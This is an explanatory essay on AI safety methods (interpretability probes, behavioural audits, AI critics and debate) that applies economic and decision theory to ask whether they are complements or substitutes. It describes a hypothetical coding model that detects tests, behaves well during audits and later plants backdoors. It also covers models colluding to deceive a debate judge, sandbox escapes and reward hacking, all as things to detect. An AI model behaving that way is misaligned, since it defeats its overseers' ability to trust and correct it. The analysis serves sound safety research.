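# Interpretability, evaluation and scalable oversight: complements or substitutes in AI safety

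## The three methods and the questions they answer

Interpretability, behavioural evaluation and scalable oversight are three families of methods that help people find out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe. Interpretability researchers read or alter a model's internal computations to learn how it produces its outputs. In behavioural evaluation, people give a model inputs and judge its outputs. Scalable oversight helps people or weaker models judge work that is too difficult for them to judge unaided.

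Large developers combine the three methods. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. This work takes staff, computing time and money, so it matters whether progress in one method makes the others more or less worth funding.

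### Grading work in training: scalable oversight

Suppose a company is building a model that writes software. A customer describes a fault, and the model edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change. Some changes run to thousands of lines, and the company's engineers cannot read them all carefully. A change may pass every test and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

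In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) designed a game to study this problem. One model puts a subtle backdoor into a Python program. The first model wins if the altered program passes the original tests, gives a wrong output on an input it chose, and goes undetected by a second model that audits the code for hidden functions. The researchers remove the comments before the audit, so the second model sees only the code.

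The company in the example meets the same problem many times a day, because training scores the model's attempts at tasks and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since the engineers cannot score everything themselves, the company uses AI critics. A critic lists what looks wrong with a change, and an engineer or a grading model uses that list to set the score. This method uses the task, the model's work and the critic's notes to answer the question of whether that particular output is good. Errors at this stage are serious because training may reward a fault that the critics regularly overlook.

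Critics are one form of scalable oversight. Another is debate, in which models argue against each other before a weaker judge. In the company's case, one model might argue that a change is safe to accept while another argues that it contains a backdoor, and an engineer would read the exchange and decide. The engineer may be unable to find a backdoor among thousands of lines but able to check the one line the opposing model points to. Engels and colleagues similarly argue that a weak judge may struggle to verify a very persuasive model's claims, and that an opponent may expose inconsistencies in them. They also note that simple debate requires both debaters to argue in earnest, and that advanced models might instead work together to deceive the judge.

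Other scalable oversight methods include iterated amplification, which splits a hard task into parts small enough to check, and weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Engels and colleagues describe scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. The definition here is a little wider because the judge who needs help is often a person.

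### Trying the model out: behavioural evaluation

After training, the company has a candidate for release and needs to find out how the model behaves when nobody is grading individual changes, so it writes scenarios. In one, the model finds a password in the customer's files that would make the task much easier but that it has no permission to use. Behavioural evaluation runs the model through a set of such scenarios and records what it does, usually with scores. The question it answers is how the model acts in the situations tried.

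Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 included scenarios much like this one. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. Help Net Security reported that most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The testers counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

Much of this work is now automated. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's procedure, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, drawn from about 1,150 scenario descriptions that people wrote. An investigator model runs each session. It can set the tested model's standing instructions, play the user, invent the results of the tested model's tool calls, and write the beginning of its replies. If a line of questioning leads nowhere, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another. A separate judge model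 then scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions covering safety, honesty, character and possible obstacles to the evaluation.

Testing also starts well before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes capability evaluations on several snapshots, or copies of the model saved during training. The company based its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

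The company can test only a finite set of scenarios, so it has to infer how the model will act in others. Testing more varied scenarios usually helps. The inference is harder if the model is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its developers intended, and deliberately behaves well during tests. For example, training might give the coding model the aim of keeping its access to customers' systems. The model might also be able to tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Because a backdoor in a test scenario would lead the company to retrain it, such a model could write clean code throughout the audit and plant the backdoor months later. Its audit transcripts could look exactly like those of a model without that aim.

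Developers plan for this possibility. One threat model in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and hide those actions from oversight. A coding model with access to many customers' software could come close to meeting all these conditions.

### Looking inside: interpretability

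Two models that behave alike in every test may still produce that behaviour in different ways, and interpretability is an attempt to see the difference. It starts from the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes on as the model processes text. Activations change with every input, whereas the model's weights are numbers fixed by training. When the coding model processes a command to delete a log file, its activations differ from those for a command to print the same file.

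*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets an ambitious standard for understanding a network's decision-making. People meet it when they can use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. The paper distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start from a concept that people already have and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it, or they can take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

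A probe belongs with the approach that starts from a concept. It is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property such as lying. The company could collect activations from sessions where it had instructed the model to hide a fault from the user, and from sessions where the model reported the fault openly, then train the classifier to tell them apart. The probe would then score how closely new activations resemble those from the concealment sessions. However, Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes depend on well-chosen data and detect correlations, which need not be the variables that drive the model's behaviour. For example, if all the concealment sessions also involved serious faults, the probe might detect serious faults instead of concealment.

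In the other approach, researchers study the network's internal parts. Single neurons, the units that make up a layer, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On a suspicious line of code, it might show a handful of active features. By reading other passages in which each feature is active, researchers might label one "file deletion", another "access permissions" and a third "avoiding notice". These labels are hypotheses, which researchers can test by turning a feature up or down inside the model and checking whether the code it writes changes accordingly.

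The company can use interpretability to ask what computation produced the model's behaviour. The method takes the model's weights and its activations on chosen inputs, and gives a reading or an explanation of what happened inside. Arb Research, in its 2025 review of technical AI safety, writes that much of this work is done in the hope of detecting dangerous capabilities or deception in a model's internals even if its outward behaviour looks perfectly safe, which is the case where the scenarios failed.

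Interpretability requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. A company has this access to its own models. A customer who can only send requests and read the replies has black-box access. Behavioural evaluation and debate can work with only black-box access, so they are easier to apply to another organisation's models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic ran its automated auditing agent on another developer's models as well as its own.

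### Where developers use each method

| Method | Question | What goes in | What comes out | Where developers use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Is this output good? | A task, the model's work on it, and help such as a critic's notes or a debate | A score or verdict on that piece of work | Mainly training; also grading in audits and monitoring |
| Behavioural evaluation | How does the model act in the situations tried? | The model and a set of scenarios | A record of its actions, usually with scores | Snapshots during training; the audit before release |
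| Interpretability | What computation produced the behaviour? | The model's weights and its activations on chosen inputs | A reading or explanation of internal states | The audit before release; potentially monitoring after it |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how different methods fit into one assessment. Its section on alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, includes a review of material from training. The company searched this material for lying and for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. The automated behavioural audit comes next. The white-box analyses come later, under the heading of the assessment's reliability, so interpretability serves partly as a check on the behavioural results.

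Monitoring continues once a model is in use, and at Anthropic the first users are its own staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring that reviews activity after it happens, in training, evaluations and internal use, and classifiers that block some actions. The company in the running example would probably do something similar. A monitoring model could read each change the coding model submits, and a probe could run on the activations at the same time, because a probe needs little computation.

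### Where the borders blur

Many current models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is an output, so anyone who receives it can read it without access to the model's internals. It may also reveal the process behind the answer. If the coding model writes that it can skip repairing a function because the tests do not cover it, a reader learns something the finished code would not have shown. Arb Research lists supervising written reasoning among black-box methods and contrasts it with studying a model's actual internal states. The method's value depends on how accurately the text describes the reasoning, and training pressure can make it less accurate. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes extracts from OpenAI's latest system card showing that the company also monitors chains of thought.

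Behavioural evaluation also overlaps with scalable oversight when it uses AI judges. In the automated audit described above, a model scores the sessions because few organisations could spare the staff to read thousands of long transcripts. The reason for using a judge is often the volume of the work more than its difficulty, but the evaluation still depends on the judge as training does, and the scores will miss any behaviour the judge fails to recognise.

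A single score can combine all three families of methods. The system card for Mythos 5.2 contains such scores, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript of the behavioural audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for some internal state, such as treating the situation as a test. A score of 1 means the state is absent from the internal readings, and a score of 6 or more means the readings connect the state to a concrete choice the model made. The transcript comes from behavioural evaluation, the readings from interpretability, and the score from the kind of judge studied in scalable oversight research.

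The categories are still useful despite these mixtures, as long as we keep track of the evidence behind each verdict. Written reasoning counts as output, however much it reveals, and an AI judge counts as scalable oversight even when it is used inside a behavioural audit. We can then trace an error to its source.

### More of the others, or less?

Suppose the company's researchers develop a much better probe for concealment. Should the company then run more test scenarios or fewer, and should it spend more on its critics or less? Economists would ask whether the methods are complements, meaning that having or improving one makes the other more valuable, or substitutes, meaning that it makes the other less valuable.

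The methods in the table answer different questions, but they can still partly substitute for one another, because the company may use all the answers to decide whether to release the model, hold it back or retrain it. A scenario in which the model plants a backdoor and a probe reading that indicates concealment are both reasons to hold the release. If the probe already catches nearly every model that the scenarios would catch, the scenarios will seldom change the company's decision, so they are less valuable even though they answer a different question.

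A behavioural finding can also prompt interpretability work. Suppose a scenario turns up a change in which the model left out a warning that the customer needed. The omission might be carelessness, which would call for more training in how to report problems, or deliberate concealment, which would be far more serious because it would cast doubt on the model's good behaviour in every other scenario. Interpretability is more valuable here because there is a particular behaviour to explain, and the behavioural finding is more valuable because researchers can investigate its cause. Anthropic followed this order in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, using interpretability to investigate cases of deception by omission found in alignment evaluations.

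Developers already consider whether a test's results would affect a decision. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic says it may omit some of the more laborious investigations for models that do not advance the frontier of capability, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. One example is the uplift trial, which can be worth skipping even though no other test directly measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

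How the answers combine also matters. Anthropic's risk report divides its case on misalignment into separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, then gives one overall assessment of risk. Good evidence for one claim is worth little if the conclusion also needs another claim that remains unsettled, but it reduces the need for evidence on the others if any one claim would be enough.

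So the answer depends on the decision at stake, how strong each method already is, and how much the methods' errors overlap. If the company trained its new probe on examples labelled by its AI critics, the probe may well miss a backdoor that the critics missed. A clean reading from the probe would then add little information beyond the critics' score.

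## What economists mean by complements and substitutes

A method's marginal value is what it adds to the result when everything else in use stays the same. A probe that repeats the critics' mistakes has a low marginal value. Under a definition from the economist Francis Edgeworth, whether two methods are complements or substitutes depends only on how the marginal value of one changes as the other improves.

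### The Edgeworth definition

Let S be the share of unsafe models that the company stops before release, a the strength of its scenario tests and b the strength of its probe. The marginal value of the probe is ∂S/∂b, the increase in S from a slightly better probe. Edgeworth's test is the sign of the cross-partial derivative ∂²S/∂a∂b, which shows whether this gain grows or shrinks as the scenarios improve. The methods are complements if the derivative is positive, substitutes if it is negative and independent if it is zero. When they are independent, a better probe raises S by the same amount however good the scenarios are.

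Many choices do not come in small amounts. A company either gives outside auditors access to a model's internals or refuses it. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, handle such choices with supermodularity, and they trace the theory to unpublished work by Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott in the 1960s. If the company can either use or leave out each of two methods, A and B, there are four possible results. The result v is supermodular if

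v(both) − v(A only) ≥ v(B only) − v(neither).

The left side is what B adds when A is already in use, and the right side is what B adds by itself. The methods are complements if the left side is strictly larger and substitutes if it is strictly smaller. If the inequality is reversed, v is submodular.

Rearranging the terms gives v(both) + v(neither) ≥ v(A only) + v(B only), which stays the same if A and B swap places. Complementarity is therefore symmetric, as Milgrom and Roberts point out. For one decision and one measure of safety, interpretability can't make evaluation more valuable while evaluation makes interpretability less valuable. To show that three or more methods are complements, it is enough to check each pair while holding the others fixed.

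Milgrom and Roberts used the theory to explain why attempts to copy single Japanese business practices in other countries had often failed. They argued that the practices supported one another, so each was worth much less without the rest. In their mathematical model, changes that would each make things worse alone can bring an improvement when made together. An AI company that tests complementary methods one at a time could therefore reject all of them.

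### When either method is enough and when both are needed

Suppose the company holds the release if the model fails a scenario or if the probe gives a suspicious reading. An unsafe model then gets through only if both methods miss it. Let a and b be the chances that the scenarios and the probe catch an unsafe model. If their misses are independent,

S = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

When the scenarios catch half of all unsafe models, adding a probe with b = 0.5 raises S from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of 0.25. When the scenarios catch 90%, the same probe raises S from 0.9 to 0.95, a gain of 0.05. The probe is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it has fewer missed models to catch. The cross-partial derivative is −1, so the methods are substitutes.

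Now suppose that the company can prevent the harm only by finding a fault and then removing its cause. The scenarios find the fault with probability a, and interpretability identifies the cause well enough for a repair with probability b. This gives

S = ab.

Raising b from 0.5 to 1 increases S by 0.25 when a = 0.5 (from 0.25 to 0.5) and by 0.45 when a = 0.9 (from 0.45 to 0.9). Better scenarios give the interpretability researchers more faults to explain. The cross-partial derivative of S is +1, so the methods are complements.

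In this example, the two methods are substitutes if the company can act on one result and complements if it needs both. The size of the gain from adding a second method depends on how strong the existing one is.

People often call safety measures complementary layers when they mean that one layer may catch what another misses. Such layers are usually substitutes, as in the either-suffices model, because each is worth less as the others improve. A layer may still be well worth adding for a gain of 0.25. Defence in depth, which uses several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, usually works this way too.

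Layers that cover each other's gaps perfectly are independent in the economic sense, not complements. If the scenarios catch 40% of unsafe models and the probe catches a different 40%, together they catch 80%, and the probe adds 40 percentage points with or without the scenarios. Any overlap makes them substitutes. When detection by either method is enough to catch a model, the second method can never add more than it would have added alone.

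A real safety process usually contains both structures. Suppose either the scenarios or the probe can reveal a fault, after which the company retrains the model. Retraining works with probability c, which depends on whether the critics recognise the fault when they grade the new outputs. Then

S = c[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)].

If the scenarios have a = 0.5, adding a probe with b = 0.5 gains 0.1 when the critics have c = 0.4 and 0.2 when they have c = 0.8. The probe and the scenarios are substitutes for each other, but both are complements to the critics. Calling all three families of methods complements, or all three substitutes, would hide this difference.

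### How the sign depends on the scale

Pharmacologists also use the either-suffices formula, which they call Bliss independence. *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy* describes two antiviral drugs that block 50% and 60% of their targets. Together they should block 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, or 80%. *Drug Combinations* adds a correction for when susceptibility to one drug is correlated with susceptibility to the other. At full correlation, the weaker drug contributes nothing.

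*The many dimensions of combination therapy* describes Bliss independence as one of the two most common baselines for drugs that do not interact. So a pharmacologist sees no interaction where an economist sees substitutes. They agree on the facts but measure the result on different scales. The economist above counted the share of unsafe models stopped, while the pharmacologist multiplies the shares that get past each drug. In the company's case the risk that remains is (1 − a)(1 − b), and its logarithm is a sum:

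ln(1 − S) = ln(1 − a) + ln(1 − b).

On this scale the probe always contributes the same amount, because it halves whatever risk the scenarios leave. Another reasonable measure is the average number of unsafe models the company develops up to and including the first that gets through. Over a long series of unsafe models, this is 1/(1 − S), and it makes the methods complements. The table applies each measure to the same probe, with b = 0.5.

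| Measure | Effect of adding the probe when a = 0.5 | Effect of adding the probe when a = 0.9 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe models stopped | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.90 to 0.95 | Substitutes |
| Logarithm of the remaining risk | Risk halves | Risk halves | Independent |
| Average number of unsafe models up to the first that gets through | 2 to 4 | 10 to 20 | Complements |

Geneticists meet the same problem when they ask whether a gene's effect depends on a person's circumstances. Men are taller than women on average, so a genetic variant that adds 1% to height adds more centimetres in men. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) studied about 300,000 people and found a significant interaction between sex and a genetic score for height (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹). The interaction was no longer significant when they used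 the logarithm of height (p = 0.09). Across 32 traits, taking logarithms removed 23% of the significant interactions between sex and genetic scores.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the results in the same order. Costantino and colleagues give the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. Similarly, a second alarm system might improve safety when used alone but reduce it when added to the first, because staff cannot keep up with so many alarms. The two systems are then substitutes on every such scale. An interpretability tool that is useless until a scenario has produced something to explain is a complement to the scenarios on every such scale.

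In most other cases someone has to choose a scale. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both, so finding an interaction on some scale is no surprise. *Annual Research Review* reports general agreement that, for yes-or-no outcomes, absolute differences are the right measure for public health. The same reasoning applies to the company's decision about what to buy. If every unsafe release does about the same harm, the expected harm is proportional to the number of unsafe releases, so the share stopped is the right measure. The logarithm is more useful for describing the probe itself, since a probe that halves the risk at one company might also halve it at another.

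### Prices and the elasticity of substitution

The problem of scale is worse in the theory of consumer choice, where economists can see what people choose but have no natural unit for satisfaction. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, note that someone's preferences among five options fit the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as well as 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. They also show why this undermines Edgeworth's test. If F(S) is an increasing function that replaces S as the measure, the cross-partial derivative becomes

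F′(S) · ∂²S/∂a∂b + F″(S) · (∂S/∂a)(∂S/∂b).

F′ is positive, so the first term keeps the original sign. The second term depends on how F curves and can cancel or outweigh the first. In the either-suffices model, taking F(S) = −ln(1 − S) makes the two terms cancel exactly.

Economists therefore also use definitions based on prices and purchases, which they can observe. In standard price theory, two inputs are complements if a rise in the price of one reduces use of the other, and substitutes if it increases use of the other. A fall in price has the opposite effects.

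Suppose stopping every unsafe model is worth £10 million to the company. Its scenarios and its interpretability work each succeed 80% of the time, and interpretability costs £2 million. The price of evaluation then falls from £7 million to £1 million, perhaps because AI investigators take over work that people used to do.

If the company needs both methods to work, the pair succeeds 64% of the time, which is worth £6.4 million. At the old prices the pair costs £9 million, so the company buys neither. At the new prices the pair costs £3 million, so the company buys both, which means cheaper evaluation has created demand for interpretability.

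If either method is enough, the company at first buys only interpretability, for a net gain of £6 million. After the price of evaluation falls, buying evaluation alone gives a net gain of £7 million. Using both would stop 96% of unsafe models, but the net gain would be £6.6 million, so the company drops interpretability.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how much a buyer changes the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes and output stays the same. If σ = 2, a 1% rise in the relative price of one input reduces its quantity relative to the other by about 2%. As Hicks and Allen explain, σ runs from zero, for goods that people must use in fixed proportions, to infinity, for perfect substitutes.

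Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, sets out a common formula in which σ is constant, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. He applies it to labour and capital. With evaluation E and interpretability I as the inputs, and Y as the amount of safety assurance they produce, it becomes

Y = [αE^ρ + (1 − α)I^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The weight α sets the relative importance of evaluation, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Setting ρ = 1 turns the formula into a weighted sum, so the inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the scarcer input comes to determine the output and σ falls to zero. Setting ρ = 0 gives the Cobb–Douglas function, for which σ = 1.

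Suppose the company has a fixed budget of £10 million, gives both methods equal weight and initially spends £5 million on each. The price of a unit of evaluation then halves, while the price of interpretability stays the same. The values of σ in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| σ | New spending on interpretability |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | £6.7 million |
| 0.5 | £5.9 million |
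| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | £5.0 million |
| 2 | £3.3 million |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | £0 |

The price fall has two effects. It gives the company a reason to replace interpretability with evaluation, and it also makes the budget go further, which leaves money for more of both. Hamermesh combines these effects in one expression. Applied here, a 1% change in the price of evaluation changes the demand for interpretability by

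evaluation's share of total cost × (σ − η) per cent,

where η measures how strongly the amount of assurance the company buys responds to its cost. If σ is greater than η, cheaper evaluation reduces demand for interpretability. If η is greater, demand rises.

A fixed budget corresponds to η = 1, which is why the effect in the table changes sign at σ = 1. If the company only has to meet a fixed standard, such as one set by a regulator, then η = 0, and cheaper evaluation reduces the demand for interpretability or leaves it unchanged. The effect therefore depends on what the company does with its savings as well as on the methods.

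The price-based definition can disagree with Edgeworth's. In Hamermesh's model, which has two inputs and constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output), more of one input raises the marginal product of the other, so evaluation and interpretability are complements by Edgeworth's test on output, even when σ = 2. Yet with a fixed budget, halving the price of evaluation cuts spending on interpretability from £5 million to £3.3 million. Milgrom and Roberts prove that a change favouring one complement increases all of them, provided that increasing one activity never forces a cut in another. A fixed budget can force such a cut.

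For consumers, Hicks and Allen define complementarity in a stricter sense that requires at least three goods. With only two goods and a fixed level of satisfaction, more of one means less of the other. With three, a fall in the price of X can lead people to buy more of both X and Y and less of Z. Similarly, cheaper scenarios might lead the company to spend less on critics and more on interpretability, because the scenarios produce more behaviour that needs explaining. Evaluation and interpretability would then be complements relative to scalable oversight.

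### Four claims about using methods together

People who call two safety methods complementary may mean that the methods are used to answer different questions, that a company can run both in the same test session without one disturbing the other, that each method raises the other's value, or that both deserve funding. Only the claim about value is complementarity in Edgeworth's sense. It neither implies nor follows from the claims about questions and sessions.

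The scenarios and the probe for concealment are substitutes if the company holds back the release whenever either one triggers an alarm. This is true even though they measure different things and the probe can read the model's activations while it works through a scenario.

Two sets of scenarios can test for the same behavior, such as planting backdoors, and still be complements. Suppose false alarms are so expensive that the company holds a release only when both sets raise an alarm. It then stops an unsafe model only if both sets catch it, so S = ab. An improvement in either set makes the other more valuable, even if the company mixes the two in one session.

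Methods can also be complements when researchers cannot use them in the same session. Suppose a model leaves out a warning in a test scenario, and researchers suspect that a feature they have labelled "avoiding notice" is the cause. They turn the feature down to see whether the warning returns. The altered session no longer shows how the unaltered model behaves, so they need separate sessions for the behavioural test and the intervention. The methods are still complements, because the test reveals the omission and the intervention helps explain it, which makes each more valuable when the other is available.

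Whether to fund both methods also depends on their costs. Suppose again that stopping every unsafe model is worth £10 million, and that either method is enough. If each catches half of unsafe models, one is worth £5 million and adding the other is worth another £2.5 million. At £1 million each, both are worth funding even though they are substitutes. If the scenarios already catch 90%, the probe adds only £0.5 million and is not worth buying at that price. If both methods are needed and each succeeds half the time, the pair is worth £2.5 million. At £2 million each, the company should buy neither, even though they are complements.

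## When a second test is worth more, and when less

The measure in the either-suffices model was the share of unsafe models stopped. This doesn't fully capture what tests are worth, because a company could stop every unsafe model by never releasing any, and tests also allow it to release the safe ones. Decision theorists cover both purposes by treating a test as a source of information and asking how much better the decision turns out, on average, if the decision-maker sees the result first.

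### What one test is worth

The value of information is the expected payoff of deciding after seeing a test's result, minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, credit Ronald Howard with introducing the idea formally in 1966. For a test T and a decision d, which here is either to release the model or to hold it,

v(T) = E[max over d of E(payoff of d | result of T)] − max over d of E(payoff of d).

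Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company's new model is unsafe. Releasing it is worth +1 if it is safe and −9 if it is unsafe, and holding it is worth 0. Without any test, releasing the model has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the company holds it and gets 0. Releasing is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is unsafe falls below 10%, where the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.9.

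The company can run its scenarios, its probe or both. Each of these tests passes 90% of safe models, and each has a miss rate m, the share of unsafe models it passes. If the company runs one test and releases the model on a pass, its expected payoff is

0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × m × 9 = 0.72 − 1.8m.

With a miss rate of 0.3, this comes to 0.18, which is the value of the test. With a miss rate of 0.5, it comes to −0.18. A pass then still lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to about 12%, but that is above 10%, so the company holds the model whatever the result and the test has no value for this decision.

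### Adding the second test

The interaction between tests A and B is v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B), where v is the value of having the given tests. This is the inequality from Milgrom and Roberts with the value of having no test set to zero, so a positive interaction means the tests are complements and a negative one means they are substitutes. The payoffs also determine the scale for measuring value, because transforming them nonlinearly would change which risks the company is willing to take.

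Assume for now that the tests' errors are independent, both for unsafe models and for safe ones. If the company releases only after two passes, its expected payoff is

0.8 × 0.9² − 0.2 × m² × 9 = 0.648 − 1.8m².

| Miss rate of each test | Chance the model is unsafe after one pass | After two passes | Value of one test | Value of both | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.2% | 7.2% | 0 | 0.198 | Complements |
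| 0.3 | 7.7% | 2.7% | 0.18 | 0.486 | Complements |
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.63 | 0.6435 | Substitutes |

In every row, the best policy with both tests is to release the model only if it passes both. When each test misses half of the unsafe models, it takes two passes to justify a release. When each misses 5%, one pass is enough, and the second test adds only 0.0135. The second test gains 0.0855 by preventing most of the remaining harm, but loses 0.072 by holding back a tenth of the safe models that the company would otherwise have released.

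The tests are substitutes when the miss rate is below about 25% and complements when it is between 25% and 60%. At 60%, even passing both tests no longer justifies a release, so the pair becomes as useless as either test alone.

Weak tests are therefore complements here and strong tests are substitutes, even though the company always holds back an AI model that fails a single test. The same rule always made tests substitutes in the either-suffices model. The results differ because of what the company would do without tests. Counting the unsafe models stopped makes sense if the company would otherwise release everything, but this company would otherwise release nothing, so it gains nothing from testing until it has enough evidence to release a model.

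### One decision or every decision

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals complements only if each becomes more valuable in every decision problem when the other becomes available. By this demanding definition, interpretability and evaluation would be complements only if each made the other more valuable for every use anyone could make of them. They show that the condition reduces to a Blackwell comparison between two auxiliary signals. One signal ranks above another in this comparison if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second, and the higher-ranked signal is then at least as valuable for every decision. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, uses "complementary" differently, for sources from which a decision-maker picks one to suit the problem and never combines them.

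Chen and Waggoner build on this work but argue that its standard is too strict, because most pairs of signals are complements for some decisions and substitutes for others. Temperature and dew point are complements for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, since rain is likely when the two are close together. They are substitutes for someone deciding how warmly to dress, since each reading makes the other less useful. Chen and Waggoner therefore define substitutes and complements for one decision problem at a time.

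Chen and Waggoner also prove that hardly any signals are substitutes for every decision. If the condition has to hold even when someone reveals only part of a signal, each signal must contain everything that all of them together would reveal about the question. So a probe and a set of scenarios can't be substitutes for all purposes unless one repeats the other. Some signals are complements for every decision, as in Chen and Waggoner's best-known example, where the signals are two independent coin flips and the decision-maker has to guess whether they differ. Seeing only one flip leaves a 50% chance of guessing correctly, while seeing both reveals the answer.

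Lying has roughly this structure. Suppose the coding model reports whether a program passed its tests, and a probe reads whether the model internally represents the program as having passed. A lie is a mismatch between the report and the representation. If the report and the representation vary like independent coin flips, someone who sees only the reports or only the probe's readings learns nothing about which reports are lies.

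The value of a second test depends on what the two teams share. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) uses the coin-flip structure to show the limits of combining forecasts. Each expert sees one flip and always forecasts 50%, so nobody can recover the answer from the forecasts. Similarly, if an evaluation team and an interpretability team each passed on only an estimated risk that the model is lying, they would lose everything the two methods could have shown together. They would need to share the reports and the readings themselves.

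Such perfect complements may be rare in practice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) repeats the example but reports no clear case of it in the AI-assisted decision tasks it examined, which included detecting deepfakes. Real signals are more often mixtures. Chen and Waggoner describe two signals that each contain a copy of one fact and half of what is needed to work out another. The signals as a whole are substitutes if the copied fact is worth slightly more to the decision-maker, and complements if the other fact is. An audit report and a set of probe readings are probably similar, with some findings that duplicate each other and some that make sense only together. It may therefore be more useful to ask whether particular findings are complements or substitutes than to ask this about whole methods.

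Whether the two tests in the release example are complements or substitutes also depends on the decision. Suppose the company's safety team has to state the probability that the model is unsafe, and the company scores the team by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Chen and Waggoner prove that signals with independent errors are always substitutes under this rule. With miss rates of 0.5, one test is worth 0.105 bits and the other adds 0.086. The same two tests were complements when the company was choosing between release and hold. The results differ because the team gains from even a small improvement in its estimate, while the company gains only when the estimate crosses 10%.

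### Where substitution can occur

*All Substitution Is Local*, an April 2026 preprint by Shah, Mandal and Azhar, examines how a decision-maker's existing beliefs affect whether two sources of information are complements or substitutes. It covers decisions with a finite list of options, such as release or hold. It expresses the interaction between the two sources as a complement force minus a substitute force. The substitute force is the extent to which the first source settles the decision. The complement force is the extent to which the first source shifts beliefs to where the second source is more useful.

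When errors are independent, the substitute force is the value of the first source alone, and the complement force is the value it adds for someone who already has the other source. In the release example with miss rates of 0.3, the complement force is 0.486 − 0.18 = 0.306 and the substitute force is 0.18, so the interaction is 0.126. With miss rates of 0.05, the complement force is 0.0135 and the substitute force is 0.63.

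By the main theorem, if no result from one source could change the decision by itself, that source never lowers the value of the other. So if one source does lower the value of the other, at least one of its possible results must be enough to change the decision by itself.

The proof is easiest to follow on a graph of the company's best expected payoff against the chance that the model is unsafe. The expected payoff from releasing falls in a straight line from +1 at a 0% chance to −9 at 100%, while the payoff from holding is always 0. The company chooses the option with the higher payoff, so its best payoff falls until the chance reaches 10%, then stays at 0. A test can move the company's estimate of the chance up or down, but the average of the possible new estimates equals the old one. If all the possible estimates lie on the same straight part of the graph, the gains and losses in payoff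 cancel and the substitute force is zero.

Shah and colleagues find the complement force by redrawing the graph for a company that will also see the second test. This graph can bend upwards but never downwards, so spreading out the estimates can raise the average payoff but can't lower it. The complement force is therefore never negative, and since there is no substitute force to offset it, neither is the interaction.

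More simply, a company that knows its tests' error rates can always ignore a result, so more information never lowers its expected payoff, as Chen and Waggoner also prove. A test that has no value alone therefore can't have negative value beside another test. This argument holds whether or not the errors are independent. Shah and colleagues say that their theorem also covers correlated sources, but they acknowledge that their two forces may not describe the real interaction in that case.

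The theorem is a reason not to drop an interpretability tool just because its readings would never change a release decision on their own. With miss rates of 0.5, a company that reasoned this way would drop both tests, although the pair is worth 0.198. However, the theorem guarantees only that such a tool does not reduce the value of the other tests. Two tests that each miss 70% of unsafe models satisfy its condition but are worthless even together.

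The next table keeps the miss rate at 0.5 and changes the chance, before any testing, that the model is unsafe.

| Chance the model is unsafe | Decision without tests | Value of one test | What the other test adds | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0 | 0.013 | Complements |
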